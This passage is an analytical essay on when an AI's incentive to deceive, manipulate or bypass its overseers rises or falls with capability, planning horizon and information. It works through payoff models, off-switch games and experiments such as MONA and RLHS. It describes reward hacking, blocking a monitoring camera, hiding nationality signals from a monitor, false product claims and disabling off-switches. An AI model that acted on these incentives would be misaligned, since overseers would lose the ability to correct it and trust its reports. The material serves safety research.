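The incentive can disappear for another reason, which is that cooperating has become more attractive. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, compares an AI's best "rogue" option, meaning one by which it seeks power in unintended ways, with its best option that isn't rogue. The choice depends on four things:

- satisfaction, or how good the non-rogue option is by the AI's own lights
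- ambition, or how much it values what success would bring
- inhibition, or how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way
- failure aversion, or how much it dislikes trying and failing.

Carlsmith describes an employee who could try to hack into her company's payment system. She has a 50% chance of getting away with about $10 million, but she would have to lie and steal, then live on the run under another identity. If she fails, the police may catch her. If she likes her job and her salary, she may decide not to try, even though $10 million would be useful to her.

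The net gain from going rogue can rise and then fall as an agent improves. Suppose going rogue is worth 100 to the agent if it succeeds, after subtracting whatever the agent dislikes about getting there, and 0 if it fails. A weak agent has a 10% chance of success and values cooperation at 30, so going rogue would leave it 20 worse off. A middling agent has a 60% chance and values cooperation at 40, so it would gain 20. The strongest agent has a 90% chance, but people now trust it with work and resources that make cooperation worth 95 to it, so it would lose 5. Its overseers may intervene as often as before, but it complies because fighting them would mean giving up too much. The reliable assistant, by contrast, complies because its overseers hardly threaten it.

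Near-certain success makes this much harder to achieve. Carlsmith points out that an AI which could take power very easily needn't worry about failing, and that with many routes available it can probably find one it doesn't mind taking. Its choice then depends on whether it prefers the result of success to the best it can get by cooperating. With a 99% chance of success, cooperation would have to be worth more than 99. That is possible if the agent's wants are limited and people can satisfy nearly all of them. If its wants are unlimited, a stronger agent may be able to do more with the same power, which makes success worth more to it. If success were worth 300, the strongest agent would expect 270 from going rogue, compared with 95 from cooperating.

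Carlsmith's *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* discusses how people might deliberately make cooperation more attractive to an AI. They would have to find out what the AI wants or offer something useful for most goals, such as computing power. The offer would have to be credible, large enough to matter and still worth making, and it would have to improve the cooperative option more than the rogue one. Carlsmith thinks rewards can do little to influence an AI that is already too dominant over humanity, but he is more hopeful about AIs whose wants are short-term or easily satisfied.

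Adding a reward to Clark's comparison shows why the conditions on the payment matter. Suppose the company promises the assistant a reward for a year of honest work and withholds it if any interference is discovered. An assistant that manipulates the manager loses the reward only when she catches it. In the worked example, the middling assistant gets caught 10% of the time, so a reward of 26 would cancel its net gain of 2.6. The strongest assistant gets caught 2% of the time, so the reward would have to be 290 to cancel its net gain of 5.8.

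A smaller reward could even make manipulation more likely. An agent that leaves for good gives up the reward, so with a reward of 8 the strongest assistant would no longer gain from bypass. Manipulation would still be worth more than 5.6 and would become the best choice. Carlsmith suggests that people could use a future ability to investigate which behaviour was really cooperative. If a later investigation had an even chance of exposing a successful deception, a reward of about 12 would deter manipulation too.

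### The single-crossing condition

Economists have a condition that rules out repeated changes of sign. Let $R(s)$ be the net gain from interfering for an agent of capability $s$. The single-crossing condition requires that for any higher capability $s''$ and lower capability $s'$,

$$R(s') \geq 0 \;\Rightarrow\; R(s'') \geq 0, \qquad R(s') > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; R(s'') > 0.$$

Under single crossing, if the net gain from interfering is positive at one level of influence, it is positive at every higher level. *Aggregating the Single Crossing Property* (Quah and Strulovici, 2012) describes this as a curve that crosses the horizontal axis just once, from negative to positive, though it may also never cross. A theorem in *Monotone Comparative Statics* (Milgrom and Shannon, 1994) gives the conditions under which the best choice moves in only one direction as a parameter changes. For a choice between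 two actions, the condition needed is single crossing.

The condition that the net gain can change sign only from negative to positive is weaker than requiring the net gain to keep rising. Net gains of −10, 5 and 3 satisfy it, because the fall from 5 to 3 doesn't change the sign. The mirror-image condition, in which the net gain can change only from positive to negative, is just as useful to someone who knows it holds.

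The condition compares two actions at a time, so it can hold throughout the worked example even though manipulation is the best choice only for agents with middling influence. As influence grows, manipulation overtakes compliance once, and bypass overtakes each of the other two once. In *Single-Crossing Differences in Convex Environments*, Kartik, Lee and Rappoport (2022) prove that if the difference in value between every two options changes sign at most once, in either direction, then the agents for which any given option is best form a single unbroken interval. That interval can lie in the middle of the range, but an option can't be best at both ends and not in between. If complying is better than interfering for weak and strong agents but worse for middling ones, the condition fails for that pair.

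A further condition applies when an agent decides how much to do of several things at once. *A Comment on "Monotone Comparative Statics"* (Amir and Rietzke, 2025) separates the direct effect of a change on each part of a decision from the indirect effect that the parts have on one another. Single crossing makes the direct effects positive. For every part to increase, doing more of one must also make the others more worthwhile. Manipulation and bypass often make each other less worthwhile, since an agent that has left gains little from the manager's good opinion. Its effort at manipulation can therefore fall even though it would gain more from manipulation than ever if it stayed.

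### How the condition fails

If greater capability only raises the chance of success and lowers the cost and the chance of getting caught, the net gain can only rise, and it changes sign at most once. For it to change sign again, some other term must move the other way. The most likely candidate is the standing loss. Suppose that successful manipulation recovers a fixed share $r$ of it, so that $\Delta = rd$. Clark's formula then becomes

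$$R = d(qr + p) - c - pd',$$

and interfering pays only if

$$d > \frac{c + pd'}{qr + p}.$$

The standing loss appears twice in the original formula. An agent that faces a larger one has more to recover, and it also has less to lose by getting caught, because it already expected to lose much of the same thing. The right-hand side of the inequality is the break-even standing loss, which falls as the agent gets better at manipulation. Whether interfering pays depends on which falls faster, the standing loss or the break-even level. With the figures from the worked example, where $r$ is 0.8:

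| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-even standing loss | 27.6 | 6.1 | 2.2 |
| Standing loss if reliability never improves | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Standing loss if the best assistant is very reliable | 10 | 10 | 0.5 |

The assistant whose standing loss stays at 10 rises above the break-even level once. The assistant that becomes reliable rises above it between low and middle influence, then drops below it again before the highest level. Overseers could produce the same reversal without changing $d$ by watching the most capable agents much more closely, which would raise $p$ again, or by making interference harder for those agents.

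Quah and Strulovici give an exact version of this idea. The net gain is a benefit, $q\Delta$, minus a burden, $c + p(d' - d)$. The benefit is always positive and the burden always counts against interfering, so neither part changes sign and each satisfies the condition by itself, but the net gain may not. Quah and Strulovici prove that every combination of two such parts with positive weights satisfies the condition exactly when the burden never grows relative to the benefit. For the assistant that becomes reliable, the burden is nearly 14 times the benefit at the low level, about half the benefit at the middle level and more than four times the benefit at the top level.

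A U-shaped case requires the same terms to change in a different order. Suppose the weakest assistant makes so many mistakes that it has a two-in-three chance of being shut down, so its standing loss is 20. The manager has no other source of information, so even a crude report fools her half the time. Training then makes the assistant much more reliable before making it much better at deception. As before, the assistant loses 1 by making an attempt, loses 30 if the attempt provokes a shutdown, and recovers 80% of the standing loss if it succeeds.

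| Capability | Standing loss | $q$ | $p$ | Break-even standing loss | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 11.7 | 5.0 |
| Middle | 2 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 8.7 | −4.2 |
| High | 2 | 0.98 | 0.005 | 1.5 | 0.4 |

The weakest assistant interferes because it will probably lose its place anyway, so getting caught leaves it only 10 worse off than it expected to be. Getting caught would leave the middling assistant 28 worse off, and it has little to hide, so it does better by being honest. The strongest has no more to hide, but it is so unlikely to get caught that even a small recovery makes interfering worthwhile. The net gain is far smaller for the strongest assistant than for the weakest, which fits a U shape as long as both gains are positive.

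Uncertainty about the overseer can also break the condition. Quah and Strulovici note that an action may satisfy it in every possible state of the world and still fail it on average. Suppose the assistant doesn't know whether its manager is careless or careful. With a careless manager, its net gain from interfering is 6, 2 and 2 at the low, middle and high levels. With a careful one, it is −4, −6 and 4. The condition holds in both cases, because the net gain changes sign at most once, and only from negative to positive. But if the two types are equally likely, the average net gains are 1, −2 and 3, a U shape that changes sign twice.

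Interfering is a gamble even when the overseer is known, which raises a similar problem. Kartik and colleagues give an example in which each agent has a number $\theta$ between −1 and 1, and there are three outcomes, worth 0, 2 and $\theta^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}$ to the agent. Every agent ranks the outcomes in the same order, because the last is always worth between 0.5 and 1.5. A coin toss between the best and the worst is worth 1 on average, which is more than the intermediate outcome only for agents in the middle of the range, where $\theta^2$ is less than a half. Now let $\theta$ stand for capability, the coin toss for an attempt to interfere, and the intermediate outcome for complying. Agents at every level of capability would prefer successful interference to compliance, and compliance to failure, but only those in the middle would gain by trying. So we can't tell how an agent's incentive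 to interfere varies with capability just from knowing that it would like to be free of its overseers and would hate to fail.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) relies on single crossing in one part of its economic model of agents whose evaluators can check only some aspects of their work. In that part, an agent divides a budget, which represents its capability, between doing its tasks and making its output harder to assess, a form of manipulation. The paper conjectures that the agent spends nothing on making assessment harder below a single capability threshold and always spends something above it.

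When the budget is tiny, the first bit of real work is worth more than any other use of the budget, so the net benefit of degrading the evaluation is negative. When the budget is large, extra work brings less and less while the gain from weaker evaluation keeps growing, so the net benefit becomes positive. By the intermediate value theorem, it must cross zero at some budget in between.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the net benefit of interfering crosses zero only once. The paper acknowledges that a complete proof would have to show that the net benefit is monotonic, which depends on details that the model leaves open. If it isn't monotonic, it could cross zero three times. Agents just above the lowest threshold would then degrade their evaluation, somewhat more capable ones would work honestly, and the most capable would degrade it again.

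## How far ahead the agent plans

Suppose the invoice assistant could persuade the manager to stop reading its Friday reports. This would take a month of working time and bring benefits over the following year, so the assistant might do it if it counted the whole year's invoices, but not if it counted only this month's. An agent's planning horizon is the number of future steps whose results it counts when it chooses. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows that the incentive to influence people can rise with the horizon, as one might expect, but can also fall with it or exist only at intermediate horizons.

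### A person whose judgement can change

The model is a Markov decision process in which the rewards come from a person whose judgement the agent can change. At each step the person is in some cognitive state $\theta$, which includes everything that affects how they judge the agent's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function $R_\theta$. An action can change the outside world, the cognitive state, or both, so an agent can get more reward by doing better work or by making the person easier to please.

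Somebody then has to decide whose judgement counts, because the same person may love at step 10 what they hated at step 1. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers. Their examples about the horizon use real-time reward, which scores each step by the person's judgement at that moment:

$$U_{\text{RT}} = \sum_{t=1}^{H} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t).$$

Here $H$ is the horizon, and $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state of the world and the action at step $t$. A recommender system that learns from clicks maximises something close to this, since people click on what they want at the time.

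The model measures influence against how a person's cognitive states would probably unfold if the agent always took a "no-operation" action, since their views would drift anyway. A policy influences the reward if it leads to a distribution of cognitive states over time that differs from this baseline. An objective creates an incentive for reward influence if every optimal policy does this. In other words, the incentive exists exactly when the agent can do better by influencing the person than it could under the best policy that leaves their views to drift.

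This is broader than manipulation because it includes honest explanations that change someone's mind. It also includes side effects, since an agent that only tries to act at random may still shift people's views. The model doesn't include an off-switch. But a person whose ratings train an agent is one of its overseers, and if the agent changes what that person wants, it also changes which corrections they will make.

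### Three effects of a longer horizon

A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If it takes five steps to teach someone a difficult idea, or to mislead them about it, an agent trained in four-step episodes can't finish doing either. An agent with five steps can still do anything it could do in four, so lengthening the horizon doesn't remove any options.

A longer horizon also gives delayed benefits time to outweigh an initial loss. In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing, which earns a reward of 10 per step. Bob initially dislikes conspiracy theories, so the first one earns −100. But it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so each later one earns 100.

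| Horizon | Total from influencing Bob | Total from doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 4 | 200 | 40 |

Influence becomes worthwhile at the third step and stays so. The system could convert Bob in one step at any horizon, so the longer horizon gives it no new ability here.

The arithmetic does not distinguish good influence from bad. Carroll and colleagues use the same numbers for an AI personal trainer that nudges a tired woman to get off the couch. She resents the first nudge but welcomes the later ones, once she has some energy.

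The remaining effect works in the opposite direction, because an agent that plans further ahead can take long-term losses into account. Clickbait gets more clicks than real news at first, but it leaves readers disillusioned and less likely to click later. Suppose, with invented figures, that a trusting reader is worth 5 for real news and 8 for clickbait, and that a disillusioned one is worth 1 at most. A system that plans one step ahead chooses clickbait. A system that plans two steps ahead starts with news, because that can bring up to 13 (5 + 8), while starting with clickbait brings at most 9 (8 + 1).

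Those 13 include clickbait at the second step, which shows that "horizon" can mean two things. If the interaction ends after $H$ steps, the best policy is to serve news until the last step and then clickbait, because there are no later rewards for clickbait to reduce. If the interaction continues and the system plans afresh at every step, it never reaches a last step, so it serves clickbait only if it plans a single step ahead. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

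These results depend on scoring each step by the person's judgement at the time. If every step were scored by Bob's original judgement, the system would leave him alone at every horizon. If every step were scored by his final judgement, converting him would be best even at a horizon of one, because the converted Bob would approve of it.

### An incentive that appears and then disappears

The delayed benefit and the delayed cost can belong to the same act of influence. An appendix by Carroll and colleagues gives a set-up in which doing nothing earns 1 at every step. Influencing the person earns −10 at the first step, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by 1 each time and eventually going below zero. The agent chooses at the start and can't change course. Over $H$ steps, influence brings a total of

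$$-\tfrac{1}{2}H^2 + 10.5H - 20,$$

and doing nothing brings $H$.

| Horizon | Influence | Doing nothing | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | 1 | −11 |
| 2 | −1 | 2 | −3 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 14 | 4 | 10 |
| 7 | 29 | 7 | 22 |
| 10 | 35 | 10 | 25 |
| 13 | 32 | 13 | 19 |
| 16 | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| 17 | 14 | 17 | −3 |

The agent can influence the person at every horizon, but doing so is its best choice only at horizons of 3 to 16 steps. The net gain from influence changes sign twice as the horizon grows, so the single-crossing condition fails when it is applied to horizon instead of capability. An agent that looks ten steps ahead expects a total of 35 from influencing the person, so it does. If the interaction lasts 17 steps, the agent finishes with a total of 14 and would have done better, by its own objective, to leave the person alone.

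A lie that takes more upkeep each month, and that the assistant can't take back, would follow this pattern. It matters that the lie can't be taken back, because the incentive to manipulate disappears at long horizons only if the agent can't stop and still come out ahead. Suppose the agent could stop at any time by taking a single loss of 10, after which the person went back to giving 1 a step. It would influence the person for ten steps, collect 35, take the loss of 10 and then do nothing. At every horizon of 11 or more, it would be 14 ahead of an agent that had never interfered.

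In a variant, the agent's planning horizon also determines whether it can influence its overseers. If the influence takes two steps to work, with a loss of 10 at each, an agent that plans only one step ahead can't exert it. In the appendix's calculations for this case, influence first becomes worthwhile at a horizon of 6 (10 against 6) and stops being worthwhile at 16 (15 against 16).

The same appendix has a table of the patterns that an incentive can follow as the horizon grows. In one, which resembles the U shape, influence is impossible at first, then worthwhile, then not worthwhile, then worthwhile again. In the figures for that row, influence loses 10 at the first step, then brings 13, then −3, then 2 at every later step. It is ahead of doing nothing at a horizon of 2, behind from 3 to 5, level at 6 and ahead again from 7.

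The table has no row for the plain U, in which influence is the best choice at the shortest horizon, stops being best, and then becomes best again for good. Another example in the appendix starts the same way. Influence earns a reward of 1 at every step, while doing nothing earns almost nothing at first and then alternates between 2 and 0. Influence is therefore best at horizons 1 and 3 but not at 2, and the best choice keeps alternating as the horizon grows. Carroll and colleagues call such examples contrived and expect most real incentives to settle down.

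A U shape could arise less artificially from two kinds of influence together. Carroll and colleagues imagine a recommender system whose designers lengthen its horizon to get rid of clickbait. The system can now learn to make users addicted, a strategy that takes too long to be rewarded within a short horizon. If, as the horizon grows, clickbait stops being worthwhile before addiction becomes worthwhile, the horizons in between are safe. If the two overlap, no horizon is safe, and a designer who checks only for clickbait will think the change has worked.

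### When the incentive lasts

Carroll and colleagues prove one general result about long horizons. It covers environments with finitely many states and no chance events, in which the person has two possible cognitive states. They start in the original one, $\theta_0$, and a particular action in a state that the agent can reach moves them to the influenced one, $\theta_1$, for good. Let $\bar{r}$ be the average real-time reward per step over an endless future. Theorem 1 requires a policy $\pi$ for which

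$$\bar{r}(\pi, s', \theta_1) - \max_{\pi_0} \bar{r}(\pi_0, s_0, \theta_0) > \varepsilon,$$

where $s'$ is the state just after the influence, $\pi_0$ ranges over the policies that never influence the person, and $\varepsilon$ is a positive number. If the condition holds, there is an incentive for influence at every sufficiently long horizon.

The proof works because the agent reaches the influenced state after a fixed number of steps, and whatever it loses on the way has no effect on an average over infinitely many steps. From then on, its lead grows by more than $\varepsilon$ a step on average, so the lead eventually exceeds any fixed loss.

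The theorem doesn't quite cover Bob's case, because he returns to his original views whenever the system does nothing. The reasoning still applies, since conspiracy theories yield an average reward of 100 in the long run and doing nothing yields 10. Clickbait fails the theorem's condition because a disillusioned reader yields less reward from then on. The influence that is worthwhile only when the agent plans 3 to 16 steps ahead also fails it, because its reward falls without limit. In the example that alternates forever, both averages are exactly 1, so the theorem is inconclusive.

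A "sufficiently long" horizon can be very long. The system that converts Bob falls 110 behind at the first step and then gains 90 a step, so it is ahead by the third. If it gained only 0.1 a step, it would need 1,100 more steps to catch up, and someone who tested it at a horizon of 1,000 steps would find no incentive. The theorem also doesn't cover shorter horizons, so the incentive may come and go several times as the horizon lengthens before it settles.

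### Planning horizon as a stand-in for capability

Every agent in this model knows exactly how the person will react and always picks the best policy for its horizon. Real agents also differ in how well they predict people, how often they succeed and how often they get caught, so a curve plotted against horizon doesn't show the effect of capability. The horizon is also different from patience, the variable in Thornley's theorem about the shutdown button.

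An agent with a very short horizon can still be good at influence. A chatbot that earns a rating for each reply has a horizon of one reply, but it may infer what the user already believes from a few sentences and tailor its answer to match. More skill would make that flattery more effective without lengthening the horizon.

In trained language models, the ability to carry out long tasks and the number of future rewards the agent counts tend to grow together. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) attributes the gains from training over many turns mainly to better execution of long tasks and recovery from errors, rather than to consistently better single actions. The advantage can shrink or reverse when the agent has fewer turns. An agent that can carry out a long task can also sustain a long deception, but this ability doesn't determine how many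 future rewards it counts when it chooses.

*SpecBench* (2026) tested coding agents for reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way that the designers wouldn't want if they understood it. The gap between the score the agents were optimising and the real quality of their work widened as they got a larger budget of steps. But a larger budget also gives an agent more attempts, which could widen the gap even if the agent never planned beyond the next one, so the result doesn't directly show the effect of planning further ahead.

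It can also be hard to tell from a system's design how far ahead it plans. Carroll and colleagues describe a video recommender that looks short-sighted because it always picks the video with the highest predicted score, but that score is the user's predicted watch time for the whole session. The company repeatedly deploys the recommender, records how long sessions last, and retrains the predictor on the new data. Each round evaluates the current way of choosing videos and then improves on it, which is a standard method for finding the best long-term policy. If the predictions are accurate enough, the recommender ends up choosing videos as a far-sighted system would. Carroll and colleagues add that this effect may be weaker in practice because predictions are often poor, users change, and companies filter the results.

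### The dispute over short horizons

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, argue for short planning horizons. Some reward hacks take several steps, and the early ones pay off only later. If training rewards each step without counting what follows, the agent has no reason to learn the early steps. To keep the agent useful, an overseer supplies the foresight by adding a score for how promising each step looks.

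One of their tests uses a small grid in which an agent should push a single box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so an agent that first blocks the camera's view with one box can score twice. With noisy approval scores, interference rose with the horizon. Agents with very short horizons often failed at the task but didn't block the camera, agents with longer ones did the task properly, and agents with the longest blocked the camera.

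In two further tests, Farquhar and colleagues trained the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash on two-step tasks. In one, the model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but very simple tests, which made bad code look good. In the other, it rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. Nationality perfectly predicted the right answer in the data, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. The model learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Short-sighted training prevented both behaviours. These tests compare only horizons of one and two steps, so they can't show whether manipulation rises and then falls as the horizon lengthens.

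The protection depends on where the approval comes from. When Farquhar and colleagues based it on the later decisions of a frozen copy of the model, the hidden signals about nationality returned, even though the training was still short-sighted. The score had reintroduced the long horizon, as it did with the video recommender. The method also doesn't prevent single-step tricks, because an agent still gains by making the overseer think well of the present step. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues say the method can't cure sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear.

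Short-sighted training may also make agents less useful. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a naive version might produce agents that can't plan for the long term at all. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, used the original team's released data from the camera grid to confirm a hacking rate of 91.5% for ordinary reinforcement learning and zero for short-sighted training with perfect approval scores. When the approval scores came from a trained classifier, which is closer to what developers would really have, the best run also showed no hacking, but the agent did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, against 99.9% with perfect scores. The training runs were brief, and the lack of hacking is weak evidence of safety when the agent mostly fails at the task.

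In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that looking too short a distance ahead can cause harm. They trained shopping assistants on ratings from simulated customers. Some customers rated the assistant right after the conversation, and others first learned whether the product met their needs. One assistant learned to falsely claim that two products had 8K resolution when trained on immediate ratings, but admitted that none of the products had it when trained on later ratings.

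Liang and colleagues then tested both kinds of assistant with 200 people. Immediate satisfaction was almost the same, at 3.74 out of 5 for the assistant trained on immediate ratings and 3.69 for the other. The benefit to the customer, on a scale from −1 for a product that fails the requirement to 1 for the cheapest one that meets it, averaged −0.16 for the first and 0.43 for the second. Regret rates were 64% and 23%. This is the clickbait effect in a trained language model, although Liang and colleagues varied when people judged the assistant, not how many steps it planned.

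Farquhar and colleagues object that feedback based on outcomes invites multi-step hacks, and they prefer other remedies for sycophancy. I think the two results are compatible. In the shopping experiment, a separate model judged whether the product was good, and nothing the assistant told the customer could affect that judgment. In the loan experiment, the assistant's text influenced the later decision that produced its score. Judging an agent by later results helps if the agent can't tamper with the evidence about those results, but a capable agent in a real workplace can often do so.

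A longer horizon also helps only if the harm from the influence eventually lowers the reward. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) argues that training on short-term preferences produces chatbots that validate users at the expense of their longer-term interests. But in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a chatbot trained on whole conversations learned some of the same tricks that appeared in training on single replies, such as stacking several questions together. The reward for a conversation was the average of the scores for its replies, so training on whole conversations added little that could penalize a trick that already scored well.

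Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, found something similar for Ash, a mental-health chatbot that most of them help to develop. In simulated conversations, they chose among possible replies by predicting how users would respond. Choosing replies to win agreement raised the rate of agreement by 7.3 percentage points, and users wrote shorter messages and disclosed less. Choosing replies only for whether users would come back days later hardly changed the rate of agreement. This is weak evidence in favour of long horizons, because predicted returns barely differed between replies and so gave the chatbot little to learn from. Replies chosen to win agreement also raised predicted returns more than replies chosen for returns did, by 1.03 percentage points against 0.78, so a better predictor of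 returns might have taught the chatbot to flatter people.

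## What the agent and the overseer each know

Clark's comparison leaves out agents that expect oversight to correct their mistakes. Such an agent has a reason to leave its off-switch alone. The strength of that reason depends on what the agent and the overseer each know. In several models, the reason doesn't weaken steadily as agents become more capable, even though more capable agents usually know more.

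### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that is considering a single action. The robot wants whatever is best for a human, but only she knows what the action is worth to her. It can go ahead without asking, switch itself off, or defer, which means proposing the action and letting her either allow it or switch the robot off. Both receive the action's value $U$ if it goes ahead and 0 if the robot is switched off.

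If the human always decides correctly, deferring is never worse than the other options. She stops the action exactly when it would do harm, which is also the best outcome for a robot that shares her goal. Deferring is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad. It has this advantage only because her choice depends on the action's value. A random shutdown would give the robot no information about the action, and the robot would do at least as well by choosing between acting and switching itself off.

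People also make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and say it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off-switch. To see how error and uncertainty trade off, they suppose that the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that the human allows an action worth $U$, with slope $\pi'$, and let $C$ be the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The value of deferring, minus the value of the better alternative, is

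$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C).$$

The term with the minus sign is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it at random. The other term is what it gains because she is more likely to allow better actions, and this gain grows with the robot's uncertainty. So the more uncertain the robot is, the less reliable the person has to be for it to defer to her.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop the normal distribution. In their version the robot needs just five numbers: the probability $g$ that the action is good, its average benefit $G$ if it is good, its average harm $L$ if it is bad, and the probabilities $r_g$ and $r_b$ that the human decides correctly in each case. Deferring beats acting alone when

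$$(1-g)\,r_b\,L > g\,(1-r_g)\,G.$$

The left side is the harm she would prevent and the right side is the benefit she would wrongly block.

Suppose the invoice assistant is 80% sure that an invoice is valid. Paying it is worth 10 if it is valid and −20 if it is fraudulent, so paying without asking is worth 4 on average. If the manager decides wrongly with probability $e$, deferring to her is worth $8 - 12e$, so deferring is better if she errs less than a third of the time. If the assistant learns enough about the supplier to be 98% sure, paying without asking is worth 9.4 and deferring is worth $9.8 - 10.2e$, so deferring is better only if she errs less than about 4% of the time.

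| Manager's error rate | Value of deferring over paying, assistant 80% sure | Same, assistant 98% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| 10% | 2.8 | −0.6 |
| 40% | −0.8 | −3.7 |

When the manager can make mistakes, a better-informed assistant can gain by acting alone in situations where a worse-informed one would gain by asking. This fits the usual assumption that the incentive to manipulate overseers grows with capability.

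The five numbers are sufficient only if the manager is as likely to misjudge a large invoice as a small one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that she errs mostly when little is at stake, which makes deferring to her more valuable than if she erred equally often whatever the stakes. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) object that Wängberg and colleagues represent a person who errs as one who minimises her own utility. In their version, the person tells the robot some of her preferences, such as how much butter she likes in a risotto, and errs because she can't distinguish options that are almost equally good. They too conclude that a robot leaves its off-switch alone only if it is uncertain about her utility.

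If designers made the robot as uncertain as possible, it couldn't tell which action to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches its evidence, and that the loss from extra uncertainty grows with the number of actions it can choose from. They also point out that, in their model, the robot can learn about the human's wishes only through the off-switch. If it could learn about them another way, it might disable the switch, learn what the human wants, and then decide what to do.

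*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two further reasons why an uncertain agent might not defer. It might not value learning, and even if it does, it might not be certain to learn people's actual preferences. According to work by Milli and colleagues, which Clark cites, an agent that always obeys a person who is not perfectly rational can serve her less well than one that acts on a good estimate of what she really wants.

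### When each side knows something the other doesn't

The human in the off-switch game knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies a version in which the human and an AI assistant each see only part of the situation. Both still receive the same payoff, and there is still no penalty for asking the human. The aim is to find the joint policy (a rule for each of them to follow) with the highest expected payoff.

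In their File Deletion Game, a user wants to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The assistant has obtained code for the job and only it knows whether the code is "legacy", made for version 1.0, or "modern", made for version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code gives 0, and running it gives:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
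|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user can base her decision only on her version. On 1.0 the average payoff from running the code is −1, so she refuses. On 2.0 it is 2, so she agrees. The expected payoff is $(-1 + 5)/4 = 1$.

They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Legacy code yields a payoff of 3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0. When the assistant asks about modern code, the user refuses on 1.0 and agrees on 2.0, where the code yields 5. The expected payoff is $(3 - 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4$, and no joint policy does better. The assistant has an incentive to bypass a perfectly rational user whose goal it shares, because she would refuse legacy code that works.

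If the user knows everything relevant that the assistant knows, there is a best joint policy in which the assistant always defers. In the reverse case, there is one in which it never defers. Both results hold even if neither side knows the whole situation. Garber and colleagues also prove that better information for either side never lowers the best achievable payoff. However, the assistant does not necessarily defer more as the user learns more, or less as it learns more itself.

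#### A better-informed user can get less deference

In a variant of the game there are three equally likely versions and two types of code:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose the user sees only the first digit of her version. She refuses to let the assistant run the code on 1.x, where running it does harm on average, and agrees on 2.0. The assistant does best by asking every time, which gives an expected payoff of 1.

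If she sees the full version number, she can refuse on 1.0 and agree on 1.1 and 2.0. Always asking would then give an expected payoff of 7/6. But for type A code, her refusal on 1.0 forgoes a payoff of 1, and her agreement on 1.1 leads to the same loss of 2 as running it without asking. The assistant therefore runs type A code without asking and asks only about type B, which raises the expected payoff to 4/3. The extra information improves the user's decisions overall but makes them less useful for type A code.

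#### A better-informed assistant can defer more

Garber and colleagues' next example has an assistant that can try to fix all the bugs in a programmer's code. The programmer is equally likely to be a novice or an expert, and knows which. The code is equally likely to have few, some or many bugs.

| | Few | Some | Many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Expert | −4 | −1 | 2 |

When asked, a novice agrees and an expert refuses. An assistant that can distinguish few, some and many bugs asks in the first two cases. It goes ahead without asking when there are many, because the fix then helps everybody. An assistant that can't distinguish "some" from "many" goes ahead in both cases. An expert with some bugs then loses 1, but an expert with many still gains 2. So the less-informed assistant asks in a third of cases and the better-informed one in two-thirds.

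The same table shows what happens if the assistant knows even less, or also knows the programmer's skill. The net gain from acting alone is how much better the best joint policy does than the best one in which the assistant may only ask or switch itself off.

| What the assistant knows | Best payoff if it may act alone | Best payoff if it may not | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0 |
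| Whether there are more than a few bugs | 1.67 | 1.50 | 0.17 |
| Few, some or many | 1.83 | 1.50 | 0.33 |
| Bugs and the programmer's skill | 1.83 | 1.83 | 0 |

As the assistant's knowledge increases, its net gain from acting alone rises from zero and then falls back to zero. An assistant that knows nothing leaves every decision to the programmer. One that knows everything can propose the fix only when it will help and switch itself off otherwise. A programmer who understands this always agrees, so the assistant never has to defer and gains nothing by refusing to. By the same reasoning, the net gain in every game of this kind is zero at both extremes and can be positive only between them.

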